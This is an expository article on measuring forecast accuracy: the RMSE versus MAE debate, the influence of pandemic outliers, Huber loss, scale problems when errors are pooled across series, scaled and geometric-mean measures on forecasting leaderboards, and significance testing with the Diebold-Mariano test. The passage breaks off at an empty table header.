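The COVID-19 pandemic produced some of the largest economic forecast errors on record. In *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, Liu and Vasnev (2026) show how much those errors can change a comparison. They took the average one-quarter-ahead forecast from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters and tested a correction that adds half of the previous quarter's error to the next forecast. If the average forecast was 1 point too low last quarter, the correction raises the next one by half a point.

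The table shows the RMSE of the corrected forecasts divided by the RMSE of the originals, so a value below 1 means the correction helped. The data run from 1969 to mid-2025, except for inflation, which starts in 1981.

| Variable | All quarters | Without 2020–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 1.16 | 0.86 |
| GDP | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Industrial production | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.99 | 1.00 |

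The 12 quarters from 2020 to 2022 make up about 5% of the unemployment record, but including them turns a 14% improvement into a 16% deterioration. The contrast is slightly larger in the data since 2000, where the ratio is 1.19 with the pandemic and 0.83 without it. Liu and Vasnev also tried adding other fractions of the last error, from a tenth to the whole. Every fraction made the unemployment forecasts worse over the full record, but fractions of about a half worked best when 2020–22 was left out.

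The correction failed because it carried the pandemic's huge errors forward. Suppose a lockdown pushes unemployment 8 points above the forecast, and the professionals then predict the next quarter perfectly. The correction adds 4 points to that perfect forecast. The sum of squared errors over the two quarters rises from 64 to 80, an increase larger than the correction could offset with many years of small improvements.

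For unemployment, the ratio of 0.86 describes how the rule worked in ordinary times, and 1.16 includes its failure after a sudden jump, which a user would need to know about. Neither ratio is the single correct one. Together they suggest correcting ordinary errors but not enormous ones, though that version of the rule would need its own test.

Both figures also make the rule look somewhat better than it would in practice, because a forecaster normally doesn't know the latest quarter's error when making the next forecast. When Liu and Vasnev replaced the missing outcome with the professionals' own estimate of it, the unemployment ratios were 1.26 with the pandemic and 0.95 without. When they used only errors that forecasters could already have calculated from published data, the best ratio without the pandemic was 0.99, so the gain almost disappeared.

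### The dispute over RMSE and MAE

Earth scientists have argued for two decades about whether to give large errors this much weight. In *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, Willmott and Matsuura (2005) objected that the RMSE mixes the average size of the errors with the variation in their sizes and the square root of the number of errors. Two models whose errors have the same average size could therefore have different RMSEs. Willmott and Matsuura recommended the MAE for all comparisons of average error.

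In 2017 they and Scott Robeson went further in Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union. They argued that comparing models by RMSE "lacks merit" and quoted Armstrong's advice, "Do not use Root Mean Square Error". As an example, they estimated monthly rainfall at South American weather stations from surrounding stations and compared the estimates with five years of measurements. The RMSE exceeded the MAE by amounts that varied erratically from station to station. They concluded that climate models are more accurate than their published RMSEs suggest.

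This conclusion holds only for readers who mistake the RMSE for the average size of the errors. The point about the number of errors is also weaker than it sounds, because only the upper limit of the RMSE grows with √n. The expected MSE is the same for ten forecasts as for a thousand. But sample size matters if large misses are rare. In the example with a one-in-ten chance of a large miss, 35% of ten-quarter records contain no large misses, compared with 1.5% of 40-quarter records. Short records will therefore often make such a forecaster look more accurate than they are.

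Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, accepted some of these concerns but opposed abandoning the RMSE. They argued that its meaning is clear and that it suits normally distributed errors better than the MAE does. They also showed, contrary to a 2009 paper by Willmott and colleagues, that the RMSE satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third.

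By the triangle inequality, the RMSE against revised data can't exceed the RMSE against first estimates plus the root mean squared revision. The MSE doesn't satisfy this inequality. If the forecast is 0, the first estimate 1 and the revised figure 2, the squared error against the revised figure is 4, while the squared error against the first estimate and the squared revision add up to only 2. The MAE does satisfy it, so the triangle inequality is no reason to prefer the RMSE to the MAE. Chai and Draxler recommended using several measures and did not claim that the RMSE was better overall.

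Hodson replied that both sides had left out the likelihood argument, which he said settles the question, because the RMSE suits normally distributed errors and the MAE suits Laplace-distributed errors. He agreed with Chai and Draxler about normal errors but criticized them for suggesting that evaluators throw out outliers. He agreed with Willmott and Matsuura that the MAE is less sensitive to outliers but noted that better alternatives exist. He also objected to routinely reporting both measures and leaving readers to choose, and argued that evaluators should instead weight each measure by how well its distribution fits the errors.

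For errors centered on zero, this test depends only on the ratio of RMSE to MAE. If we give each distribution the spread that fits the data best, the log-likelihood of the Laplace distribution minus that of the normal is

n × log[(RMSE / MAE) / 1.316]

A ratio above about 1.32 therefore favors the Laplace distribution and the MAE, and a lower one favors the normal distribution and the RMSE. For D's ten errors, the Laplace distribution is about twice as likely as the normal, which is not decisive. With the same ratio and 40 errors, it would be about 18 times as likely.

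Hodson's answer is convincing if the goal is to learn which model the data support, but it doesn't settle which forecasts are more useful, because the distribution of the errors doesn't show how much harm they do.

### Are large misses the costly ones?

The strong weight on large misses is an advantage if large misses do disproportionate harm. A pension fund may be able to absorb many half-point errors in its inflation forecasts but have to sell assets at a loss after a single three-point error. For this fund, C is a better forecaster than D, and the RMSE ranks them correctly.

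Stephen Taylor, a finance researcher, made a related point in the 1992 exchange with Armstrong and Collopy on error measures. Market prices occasionally change dramatically, which produces outliers in the forecast errors. Taylor wrote that researchers in finance would consider it dubious to exclude these outliers, because the price changes are real events with important practical consequences. A recording error in the data is different, since no one gained or lost money from it.

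But this is a reason to keep large misses in the evaluation, not to square them. Taylor advised checking whether results still hold with absolute errors instead of squared ones. He also said that any serious claim about financial forecasts should include an evaluation of what the forecasts would have meant for people in the market.

How steeply costs have to rise for C to be the better choice is easy to work out. Suppose that the cost of an error is proportional to its size raised to a power p, so that p = 1 gives absolute error and p = 2 gives squared error. D's average cost is lower than C's if

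9 × 0.5ᵖ + 3ᵖ < 10

which is true for any positive p below about 1.83. At that value, doubling an error multiplies its cost by about 3.6. Users whose costs rise more slowly than this should prefer D, and users whose costs rise faster should prefer C.

In some cases, the harm from a forecast error levels off as the error grows. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2022) describes how Australia's Bureau of Meteorology chose a measure for its forecasts of daily maximum temperature. According to anecdotal evidence, the public tolerated errors of about 1°C and disliked errors of 4 or 5°C. But an error of 9°C hurt the Bureau's reputation only slightly more than one of 8°C, whereas squared error would count it as 27% worse.

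### What each remedy costs

Evaluators who don't want a few quarters to decide a ranking have several options. They don't all lead to the same ranking of C and D:

| Measure | C | D | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 1.00 | 1.06 | C |
| MAE | 1.00 | 0.75 | D |
| Median absolute error | 1.00 | 0.50 | D |
| RMSE without the quarter of D's large miss | 1.00 | 0.50 | D |
| Huber loss, threshold 1 | 0.50 | 0.36 | D |
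| Huber loss, threshold 2 | 0.50 | 0.51 | C |

The mean absolute error (MAE) weights each miss in proportion to its size. However, it is minimized by forecasting the median rather than the mean, and it is slightly less precise when the errors are normal, taking about 14% more forecasts to match the precision of the RMSE.

Fitting a model on absolute errors can also help, because a few extreme observations can shift least-squares estimates substantially. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) found that, after the pandemic began, forecasts of the monthly change in unemployment stayed stable and plausible when models were fitted on absolute error but became erratic when they were fitted on squared error.

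The median absolute error is the middle value when the errors are sorted by size. D's would be 0.5 even if the large miss had been 300 points. This makes the median very robust, but a forecaster could be disastrously wrong in four of every ten quarters without affecting the score. The median also needs about 2.7 times as many forecasts as the RMSE to measure the spread of normally distributed errors equally precisely.

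An evaluator can trim the sample by leaving out extreme periods and computing the RMSE from the rest. For example, *MACROCAST* (2026) tests a macroeconomic forecasting model on data from August 1999 to December 2024 but leaves out forecasts for January to June 2020 so that the start of the pandemic doesn't distort the comparison.

The result then depends on which periods the evaluator removes. *MACROCAST* drops two quarters, and Liu and Vasnev drop twelve. Liu and Vasnev exclude 2022 as part of the pandemic, but in a separate comparison they treat it as the start of the post-pandemic period. An evaluator who chooses the dates after seeing the results can pick ones that favor a preferred model. Dropping the same periods for every forecaster also matters, because dropping each forecaster's own worst quarters would reward those who made the worst mistakes.

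Trimming also makes large future misses look less likely than they are. Without the large miss, D's RMSE is 0.5. Someone who treated this as the standard deviation of normally distributed errors would expect a miss of 3 points or more about once in 500 million forecasts, but D missed by that much in one forecast out of ten.

**Huber loss.** The statistician Peter Huber proposed a compromise in 1964 that squares small errors but charges large ones in proportion to their size:

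L(e) = e² / 2 if |e| ≤ a

L(e) = a × |e| − a² / 2 if |e| > a

The threshold a marks where the loss changes from a curve to a straight line. Taggart reports that the Bureau of Meteorology wanted a measure that agreed with two judgments. Five errors of 1°C should be better than four perfect forecasts and an error of 4°C. An error of 9°C and a perfect forecast should be better than errors of 8°C and 4°C. The MAE fails to match the first judgment and the MSE fails to match the second, but Huber loss with a threshold of 3°C agrees with both:

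| Measure | Five errors of 1°C vs. four perfect forecasts and a 4°C error | Errors of 9°C and 0°C vs. errors of 8°C and 4°C |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1.0 vs. 0.8 | 4.5 vs. 6.0 |
| MSE | 1.0 vs. 3.2 | 40.5 vs. 40.0 |
| Average Huber loss | 0.5 vs. 1.5 | 11.25 vs. 13.5 |

The main drawback is that someone has to choose the threshold. D beats C if the threshold is below about 1.88 and loses if it is above. The units are also awkward, and the best forecast under Huber loss is neither the mean nor the median. If inflation is equally likely to be 1%, 2% or 6%, the best forecast with a threshold of 2 is 2.5%, halfway between the median and the mean. It would still be 2.5% if the highest outcome were 60%. This insensitivity is helpful if the forecaster has little idea how bad the worst case could be, but dangerous if the user needs to prepare for it.

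Huber loss can make trimming outliers less important. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) tests language models' estimates of economic indicators and uses a regression fitted with Huber loss to weight each indicator in the overall score. Removing the pandemic observations, 5.55% of the sample, changed the sign of only one of the 16 coefficients, and the same language model came first.

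**Reporting each period's share.** The evaluator can also keep the RMSE and show where it comes from. The share of period i in the squared total is

eᵢ² / (e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²)

To compare forecasters, it is more useful to show how much each period contributed to the difference between them. In each of the nine quarters with small errors, D gains 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 on C, for a total of 6.75. In the quarter of the large miss, D loses 9 − 1 = 8 and ends up 1.25 behind. On a chart of the running total, D's lead would grow steadily, then vanish in a single quarter. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (2026) plots running totals of this kind to compare its models through 2020 and 2021.

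The same calculation can show how much of an improvement comes from a few forecasts. Liu and Vasnev introduce their correction with monthly forecasts of airline passenger miles in 1953, where it cuts the MSE by 31%, from 150 to 103. April accounts for more than half of the net reduction, because its error falls from 20 to 9.5. Without April, the MSE would fall by only about 18%, from 127 to 105.

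SUERF's *The Bewildering Effects of COVID-19 and Other Recessions on Forecast Accuracy Measurements* notes that a few observations can decide how models rank. One response is to report results separately for different phases of the economy. Siliverstovs (2021), in *Gauging the Effect of Influential Observations on Measures of Relative Forecast Accuracy*, cites earlier findings that pooling recessions and expansions typically gives a biased picture of a model's accuracy in each. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), a study of estimates of Singapore's current GDP growth, reports errors before, during and after the pandemic, and for the whole period with and without the pandemic.

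Separate results don't produce a single winner, so users have to decide which conditions matter most to them. Splitting the forecasts also leaves fewer in each group. A recession may last only three or four quarters, and an RMSE based on so few errors is very imprecise even if the errors are normally distributed.

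## Averaging squared errors over many series

When an evaluator pools squared errors from many series, one series can determine the ranking of forecasting methods because its values are larger, just as one large miss can determine the ranking within a single series.

Suppose that methods G and H each forecast inflation, in percent, and employment, in thousands of jobs. G always misses inflation by 1 point and employment by 60,000 jobs. H always misses by 2 points and 50,000 jobs. With equally many forecasts of each series, the pooled RMSEs are

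G: √[(1² + 60²) / 2] = 42.4

H: √[(2² + 50²) / 2] = 35.4

H looks better, but inflation hardly counts. H would still rank first if it missed inflation by 30 points every time. Now count employment in millions of jobs instead:

G: √[(1² + 0.06²) / 2] = 0.71

H: √[(2² + 0.05²) / 2] = 1.41

G now wins easily, although neither method's forecasts have changed. Multiplying a series by c multiplies its squared errors by c², so the choice of unit implicitly weights the series in the average. In this example, the two methods tie if employment is measured in units of about 19,000 jobs.

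Even when every series is in the same unit, those with large values can dominate the pooled MSE. If a shop's forecasts are 10% off for a product that sells 10,000 units a day and for one that sells 10, the errors are 1,000 units and 1 unit. The big seller then counts a million times as much in the pooled MSE, and a thousand times as much in the pooled MAE. The shop may want big sellers to count for more, but probably not in proportion to the square of their sales.

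### Five series out of 1,001

The best-known case of this problem is the M-competition, in which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues tested forecasting methods on 1,001 business, economic and demographic series. Their results, published in 1982, included MSEs averaged over series with very different scales.

In 1986 the econometrician Arnold Zellner claimed that the competition's Bayesian method was the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE. Two years later the statistician Chris Chatfield re-examined the data and, according to *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, found that five series dominated the RMSE rankings and the other 996 had little effect on them.

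This result can occur without an extraordinary difference in scale. If the errors in five series are 100 times as large as those in the other 996, the five series account for 98% of the total squared error and 33% of the total absolute error.

Fildes and Makridakis (1988), in *Forecasting and loss functions*, agreed with Chatfield and attributed good MSE results in the competition entirely to a few series and the effects of scale. Zellner had argued that evaluators should judge forecasts by the same loss function that forecasters use to fit their models. Fildes and Makridakis replied that a single forecast has too many uses for this to be practical, and that there was little evidence it would change which methods did best.

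The Bayesian method may have done well on the other 996 series too, but its pooled RMSE was no evidence of that.

### Armstrong and Collopy's experiment

Armstrong and Collopy used data from the same competition to test how much the rankings of forecasting methods depend on which series are sampled. They divided 90 annual series into five subsamples of 18, and 101 quarterly series into five subsamples of about 20. Within each subsample, they ranked 11 methods (13 for the quarterly data) by six error measures.

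Two of the measures summarize absolute percentage errors, MAPE by their mean and MdAPE by their median. Another two use the relative absolute error, which is a method's absolute error divided by that of the no-change forecast. If the outcome is 115, the method predicted 120 and the no-change forecast was 105, the relative absolute error is 5/10 = 0.5. Armstrong and Collopy summarized these ratios by their geometric mean (GMRAE) and their median (MdRAE). "Percent Better" is the percentage of forecasts that were more accurate than the no-change forecast. The sixth measure is the RMSE.

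A reliable measure should rank the methods similarly in every subsample. The table shows the average rank correlation between subsamples, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

| Measure | Average | Annual, 1 year ahead | Annual, 6 years ahead | Quarterly, 1 quarter ahead | Quarterly, 8 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent Better | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
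| MdRAE | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| GMRAE | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| MAPE | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| MdAPE | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| RMSE | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.14 | −0.13 |

For quarterly forecasts eight quarters ahead, the RMSE ranking of methods in one subsample was useless as a guide to their ranking in another. Armstrong and Collopy concluded that researchers should not use the RMSE to generalize about which methods are more accurate.

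They also calculated that the RMSE would need 170 annual series to match what Percent Better achieved with 18. For this they used a significance formula,

Z = r × √(N − 1)

where r is the rank correlation and N the number of series. For Percent Better, r was 0.82 and N was 18, so Z was 3.38. With the RMSE's r of 0.26, N has to be 170 to reach the same Z. But in the standard form of this test, N is the number of items ranked, which here would be the 11 methods. The calculation also holds r fixed, although averaging over more series should make rankings more stable. The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how reliability rises with the length of a test, allows for this. Applied to the same correlations, it gives about 230 series. Both figures are rough, but they agree that the RMSE needed roughly ten times as many series or more.

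A measure can also be reliable without capturing accuracy. Ranking the methods alphabetically, for example, would give a perfect correlation between subsamples. Percent Better is stable partly because it ignores the size of the errors, so a method that narrowly beats the no-change forecast 60% of the time and fails badly the rest of the time still scores well. To check whether the measures captured accuracy, Armstrong and Collopy compared each one's ranking of the methods with the average ranking from all six. The RMSE had the lowest correlation with this consensus (0.62) and Percent Better the next lowest (0.69). In the exchange that followed, Dennis Ahlburg and Robert Fildes both objected to treating consensus as a virtue. Fildes pointed out that two sound measures may disagree because they measure different things.

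### Squaring or scale?

Each series had only one error per horizon, so the RMSE in the table is the square root of the average of about 18 or 20 squared errors, each from a different series and in that series' own units. The other five measures all remove the units in some way. The RMSE therefore differed from them in both squaring and scale, so the experiment doesn't show that squaring was at fault.

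Another result in the same article helps to separate the effect of scale from the effect of squaring. Armstrong and Collopy added up each method's errors over all horizons in a series and divided the total by the corresponding total for no change. They did this once with absolute errors and once with squared errors, taking the square root at the end. The two resulting rankings of the methods had a correlation of 0.996 for the annual series and 0.991 for the quarterly ones. Squaring made almost no difference once the errors were relative to a benchmark, which suggests that scale caused most of the RMSE's poor performance.

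In his commentary, Chatfield likewise considered it "perfectly reasonable" to fit a model of a single series by least squares and judge its forecasts by MSE, but said it could be disastrous to average raw MSEs across series. He proposed testing any pooled measure by converting one series from dollars to pounds, which should not affect the comparison. Armstrong and Collopy also limited their conclusions to comparisons across many series, and thought the RMSE might suit cases where large errors are the main concern and scale is not a problem.

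### Dividing by a benchmark

The oldest repair is Theil's U2, which Henri Theil described in 1966. It divides a method's RMSE on one series by the RMSE of the no-change forecast for the same periods:

U2 = RMSE of the method / RMSE of no change

The units cancel, and a value below 1 means that the method beat the no-change forecast. The Bank of England's inflation forecasts, for example, had a U2 of about 0.73 at four quarters ahead over 2015–25, since the no-change RMSE was 1.37 times the Bank's. U2 never became popular outside economics. Only 2% of the 145 experts in the 1982 survey preferred it, and Armstrong and Collopy admitted that they themselves had trouble remembering what it meant.

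Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed dividing by the average size of past changes instead. With training data y₁ to y_T, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is

MASE = MAE / [(|y₂ − y₁| + … + |y_T − y_T₋₁|) / (T − 1)]

The denominator is the MAE that the no-change forecast would have had in the training data. For seasonal series, evaluators usually replace each change with the change from the same season a year earlier. The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) squares both parts:

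RMSSE = √{MSE / [((y₂ − y₁)² + … + (y_T − y_T₋₁)²) / (T − 1)]}

The 2020 M5 competition, which tested forecasts of retail sales, used a weighted average of RMSSEs in which products with higher dollar sales counted for more. The organizers could therefore choose the weights openly instead of having the units of measurement determine them.

To apply these measures to G and H, suppose the no-change forecast has an RMSE of 2 points for inflation and 100,000 jobs for employment in the test period, and 1 point and 80,000 jobs in the training data.

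| Measure | G, inflation | G, employment | G, average | H, inflation | H, employment | H, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| RMSSE | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 2.00 | 0.63 | 1.31 |

G ranks first on both measures, whether employment is in thousands or millions. This seems sensible because G's inflation errors are half the size of H's and its employment errors are only a fifth larger.

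### When the benchmark error is close to zero

A series with a very small denominator can still dominate the average. Suppose employment was so steady in the training data that the no-change RMSE was only 5,000 jobs. G's RMSSE for employment rises to 60/5 = 12 and H's to 10. The averages over both series become 6.5 for G and 6.0 for H. H now comes first, although the forecasts and outcomes in the test period have not changed.

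Short histories make such accidents more likely. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), a simulation study, calculated the MASE denominator for monthly series with 24 observations, which leaves 12 year-on-year changes to average. For one type of series, the denominator's standard deviation across simulations was 33% of its mean, compared with 9% for series of 200 observations.

Measures that divide by the benchmark's error in a single period fail even more easily, because the no-change forecast has zero error whenever two consecutive values are equal, and the ratio is then infinite or undefined. Hyndman and Koehler illustrated this with three ordinary series, including a lubricant's monthly sales, many of which were zero. Of the measures they compared, only the MASE gave a usable number for all three. Its denominator is zero only if the training data never change.

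### Averaging ratios

The way the ratios are combined also matters. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, give the example of a method that halves the benchmark's error on one series and doubles it on another. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their ordinary average is 1.25, so the method looks 25% worse than the benchmark. If the method is used as the benchmark instead, the ratios become 2 and 0.5, their average is again 1.25, and the original benchmark looks 25% worse.

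The geometric mean avoids this contradiction. For m series with ratios r₁ to r_m, it is

(r₁ × r₂ × … × r_m)^(1/m)

which is 1 in this example. It also protects the comparison of G and H from the small denominator. With the steady employment data, the geometric means of their RMSSEs are √(1 × 12) = 3.46 and √(2 × 10) = 4.47, so G stays ahead. Dividing one by the other gives

√[(1/2) × (60/50)] = 0.77

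and the benchmark has dropped out. Any other benchmark would give the same 0.77.

But a single perfect forecast would make the geometric mean zero, however bad the other forecasts were, and a single perfect benchmark forecast would make it infinite. Armstrong and Collopy therefore replaced relative errors below 0.01 with 0.01 and those above 10 with 10. This affected 4.1% of the relative errors for one-quarter-ahead forecasts, but only 0.7% of those calculated from errors summed over all eight quarters.

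In a geometric mean of RMSE ratios, one per series, large misses keep their extra weight within each series, but in a geometric mean of ratios of single errors they lose it. Davydenko and Fildes compare two methods with the same expected squared error, one with normal errors and the other with heavy-tailed errors. The GMRAE of the heavy-tailed method relative to the other is about 0.69, which looks like a 31% improvement. The ratio is this low because the heavy-tailed method makes many very small errors, and its occasional huge ones raise the GMRAE only a little.

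The relative geometric root mean squared error, which Fildes proposed in 1992, has the same property despite its name. It multiplies the squared errors instead of adding them, so the root cancels the squares and leaves the geometric mean of the absolute errors.

| Measure | Still squares errors? | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Theil's U2 | Yes | No change was almost perfect in the test period |
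| RMSSE | Yes | The training data hardly vary or are very short |
| MASE | No | As for RMSSE |
| GMRAE | No | Any single error of zero, by the method or the benchmark |
| Geometric mean of RMSE ratios | Yes, within each series | A perfect record on any series |
| Geometric mean of MAE ratios | No | A perfect record on any series |
| Percent Better | No | Ignores the size of errors |

Davydenko and Fildes recommend the geometric mean of MAE ratios, with longer series counting for more. They tested it on 412 products of a consumer goods manufacturer, whose staff often adjusted the software's sales forecasts by hand. The adjustments raised the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) from 48% to 57%, but reduced errors by 10% as measured by the geometric mean of MAE ratios. The MAPE result came largely from months with low sales, when even a modest error is a large percentage of sales.

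### How current leaderboards combine datasets

Pooling has become more important with pretrained time series models. Developers train such a model once on a large collection of series and then apply it to series outside that collection, so they need to show that it works on many kinds of data. They usually do this on public leaderboards, which score every model on the same datasets.

The main leaderboards of 2025 and 2026 avoid pooling raw errors, and their headline scores for single-number forecasts don't square errors at all. They use MASE within each dataset and differ mainly in how they combine the results:

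- **GIFT-Eval** ranks all models on each of 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon, and sorts them by their average rank.
- **fev-bench**, which Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, describe, has 100 forecasting tasks. It sorts models by win rate, the probability of beating a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. It also gives a "skill score" based on a geometric mean.
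- **TIME**, the subject of *It's TIME* (2026), divides each model's MASE by that of a seasonal no-change forecast and takes the geometric mean over 98 tasks.

The skill score on fev-bench is

Skill = 1 − (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_m)^(1/m)

where each r is the model's error on a task divided by that of the seasonal no-change forecast. A skill of 0.3 means errors 30% lower than the benchmark's on average. Like Armstrong and Collopy, Shchur and colleagues limit extreme ratios, in their case to between 0.01 and 100. They also checked that no task had the near-zero denominators that can ruin a MASE.

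These are only two approaches, because a win rate is an average rank on a different scale, as *Chronos-2* (2026) points out. Unlike geometric means, average ranks ignore the size of the differences between models. Suppose one model's errors are 1% smaller than another's on three datasets and 30% larger on a fourth. The first model wins on 75% of the datasets, but the geometric mean of its errors is 6% larger.

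### Does the choice change the rankings?

In *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, Sikder and Pillutla (2026) sorted the GIFT-Eval entries by average rank and by geometric mean, using scores from September 7, 2026. The two methods put different entries first, and one entry was 43rd by average rank but 7th by geometric mean. By average rank, a statistical test could not separate the leader from two other entries. By geometric mean, the leading group had 16 or 17 entries, depending on the test.

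A model's average rank also depends on which other models are included. If a new model scores between two others on a dataset, the worse of the two drops a place on that dataset and the better one keeps its rank. On GIFT-Eval, limix_moe, CastStar and Falcon-Agent had average ranks of 20.59, 20.76 and 20.85. After three unrelated models were added, their averages were 22.24, 22.23 and 22.15, which reversed their order. Across four leaderboards, Sikder and Pillutla found 43 such reversals between pairs of top-ten models that nobody had rerun. A geometric mean can't produce these reversals because it uses only the model's own errors and those of the benchmark forecast.

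However, geometric means can still depend heavily on one dataset, though the cause is no longer the units, as it was in the M-competition. In 28 of the 45 comparisons between top-ten models on GIFT-Eval, a single dataset accounted for more than half of the estimated variance of the difference. It was most often a solar power dataset, which enters the average eight times at different frequencies and horizons. With average ranks this happened in only 3 of the 45 comparisons, because even an enormous margin can move a model only a limited number of places.

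Squaring seems to matter less for these models than the choice between ranks and geometric means. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, compared rankings by MASE with rankings by the geometric mean of RMSE ratios, using modified copies of real series. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was between 0.87 and 0.91, so with ten models, the two measures ordered only two or three of the 45 pairs differently on average. But four of the ten were simple methods that usually came far behind, and any measure would order most pairs that include them the same way.

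The effect of squaring is easier to see where outcomes are skewed. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, tested 25 methods on the monthly spending of 1,887 customers of their company, a marketplace for technical repair work. Many customers spend nothing in some months and a lot in others. The same methods did well on both RMSSE and MASE, but those in the middle of the table moved:

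| Method | Place by RMSSE | Place by MASE |
|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | 1 | 4 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 3 | 1 |
| TSB | 9 | 14 |
| Median of 12 months | 11 | 8 |
| Croston | 13 | 17 |

Croston's method and its variant TSB, which estimate average demand, fall in the rankings when the measure changes from squared to absolute errors, while the 12-month median rises. This is expected, because squared error favors means and absolute error favors medians. A leaderboard that uses only MASE therefore puts models that forecast means at a disadvantage on skewed data.

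An even larger change came from scoring the company's total instead of each customer. The company's own method, which takes the same month of last year and adjusts for recent growth, ranked 2nd of 19 methods on the total and 23rd of 25 on individual customers. When both comparisons used the same 19 methods and dates, it ranked 2nd and 17th. Errors for different customers partly cancel in the total. The total typically moved by 7% of its average level in a month, compared with 32% for the median customer, and even a crude method forecasts such a smooth series well.

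Giving larger customers more weight had a smaller effect, moving the company's method only from 23rd to 20th, because a weighted average still counts every customer's errors, including those that cancel out in the total. Islam and Mohammed also found that a similar method came first on total sales and last on individual series in the M5 retail data.

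## How far a lower score settles which model is better

C has a lower RMSE than D over ten quarters (1.00 compared with 1.06), but another ten quarters could easily have reversed their order. Anyone choosing between two models needs to know whether the gap in their scores is larger than chance would normally produce, and whether another reasonable way of scoring the same forecasts would favor the other model.

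### The Diebold-Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, proposed what has become the usual check for chance. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe it as essentially a robust t-statistic. The evaluator first calculates the difference between the two forecasters' losses in each period:

dₜ = L(e₁ₜ) − L(e₂ₜ)

The next step is to average these differences. If the two forecasters are equally accurate by this measure, the expected difference is zero. To judge whether the average is far from zero, the evaluator needs its standard error:

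SE = √{[g₀ + 2 × (g₁ + … + g₍ₕ₋₁₎)] / n}

Here h is the forecast horizon, g₀ is the variance of the differences, and gₖ is the covariance between differences k periods apart. The covariances allow for overlap between forecasts. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error. In a long record, a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

C and D forecast one quarter ahead, so successive forecasts don't overlap. D's squared error minus C's is −0.75 in nine quarters and +8 in the other. The average difference is 0.125, with a standard deviation of 2.77 and a standard error of 2.77/√10 = 0.875. The t-statistic is only 0.14, so C's lead on RMSE is almost no evidence that C is the better forecaster. D's lead on MAE is not significant either, with a t-statistic of 1.0.

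Confirming the lead on squared errors would take far more data than confirming the lead on absolute errors. If D has the one-in-ten chance of a large miss assumed earlier, the expected t-statistic would reach 2 after about 36 quarters (9 years) on absolute errors and about 1,764 quarters (441 years) on squared errors.

Overlapping forecasts lengthen the wait. In the earlier example of four-quarter-ahead forecasts, errors one, two and three quarters apart had correlations of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. If both forecasters' errors follow this pattern and are normal with a mean of zero, the correlations between the differences in squared error are the squares of these numbers. The variance of the average difference is then larger by a factor of

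1 + 2 × (0.75² + 0.50² + 0.25²) = 2.75

An evaluator who ignored the overlap and found a t-statistic of 2.0 should have found 1.2.

### What the test assumes

Diebold and Mariano designed the test to work with many loss functions, including asymmetric ones. The forecast errors can be biased, non-normal and correlated, both over time and between the two forecasters. But the standard version assumes that the loss differences behave the same way throughout the record, with a constant mean and a finite variance. It also needs enough periods for the average loss difference to be roughly normally distributed. In 1997, Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a correction for short records that shrinks the statistic and raises the threshold. Coroneo's threshold of 2.57 for 20 quarters serves a similar purpose.

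A large miss by one forecaster weakens the test because it raises the standard error along with the average. If n − 1 of the differences equal a and the remaining one equals b, with b above a, the t-statistic is

t = [(n − 1) × a + b] / (b − a)

For C and D, a is −0.75 and b is 8. If D's large miss had been 30 points instead of 3, b would have been 899 and D's RMSE would have been 9.5, but the t-statistic would have been only 0.99. It stays below 1 however large the miss, because one large miss in ten quarters is poor evidence of how often large misses happen.

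Diebold and Mariano also suggested a sign test, which counts only how often each forecaster came closer. D came closer in nine of the ten quarters. If each were equally likely to come closer in any quarter, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The test favors D, but it ignores the size of the errors, so it is of little use to someone who fears a 3-point miss.

A large miss that both models share can make a small difference look significant. Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, compares two models of the US wheat market, one using Chicago prices and the other Kansas City prices. Over 16 quarters, the Kansas City model's MSE for domestic wheat consumption was 19% lower. Ashley tested the difference with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed errors to estimate how much the result varies. He ran the procedure 100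 times, and the middle half of the significance levels ran from 0.3% to 3%. But both models had missed badly in the third quarter of 1996. Without that quarter, the reduction was still 15%, but the significance levels rose to between 3% and 14%.

Ashley argues that no test of the MSE is sensible with such an outlier in so short a record, because the tests assume that all the errors come from the same distribution. But the outlier could be a rare draw from the same heavy-tailed distribution as the other errors. Sixteen quarters are too few to tell which view is right, and the significance of the result depends on which one is.

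### How long the test period must be

Ashley also simulated how large a reduction in MSE must be to be significant. For each setting, he generated a million pairs of error series with equal true variances and found the ratio of sample variances that only 5% of the pairs exceeded. The table converts his ratios for normal errors into the percentage by which one model's MSE must be below the other's.

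| Correlation between the two models' errors | Correlation between successive errors | 20 periods | 40 periods | 80 periods | 160 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
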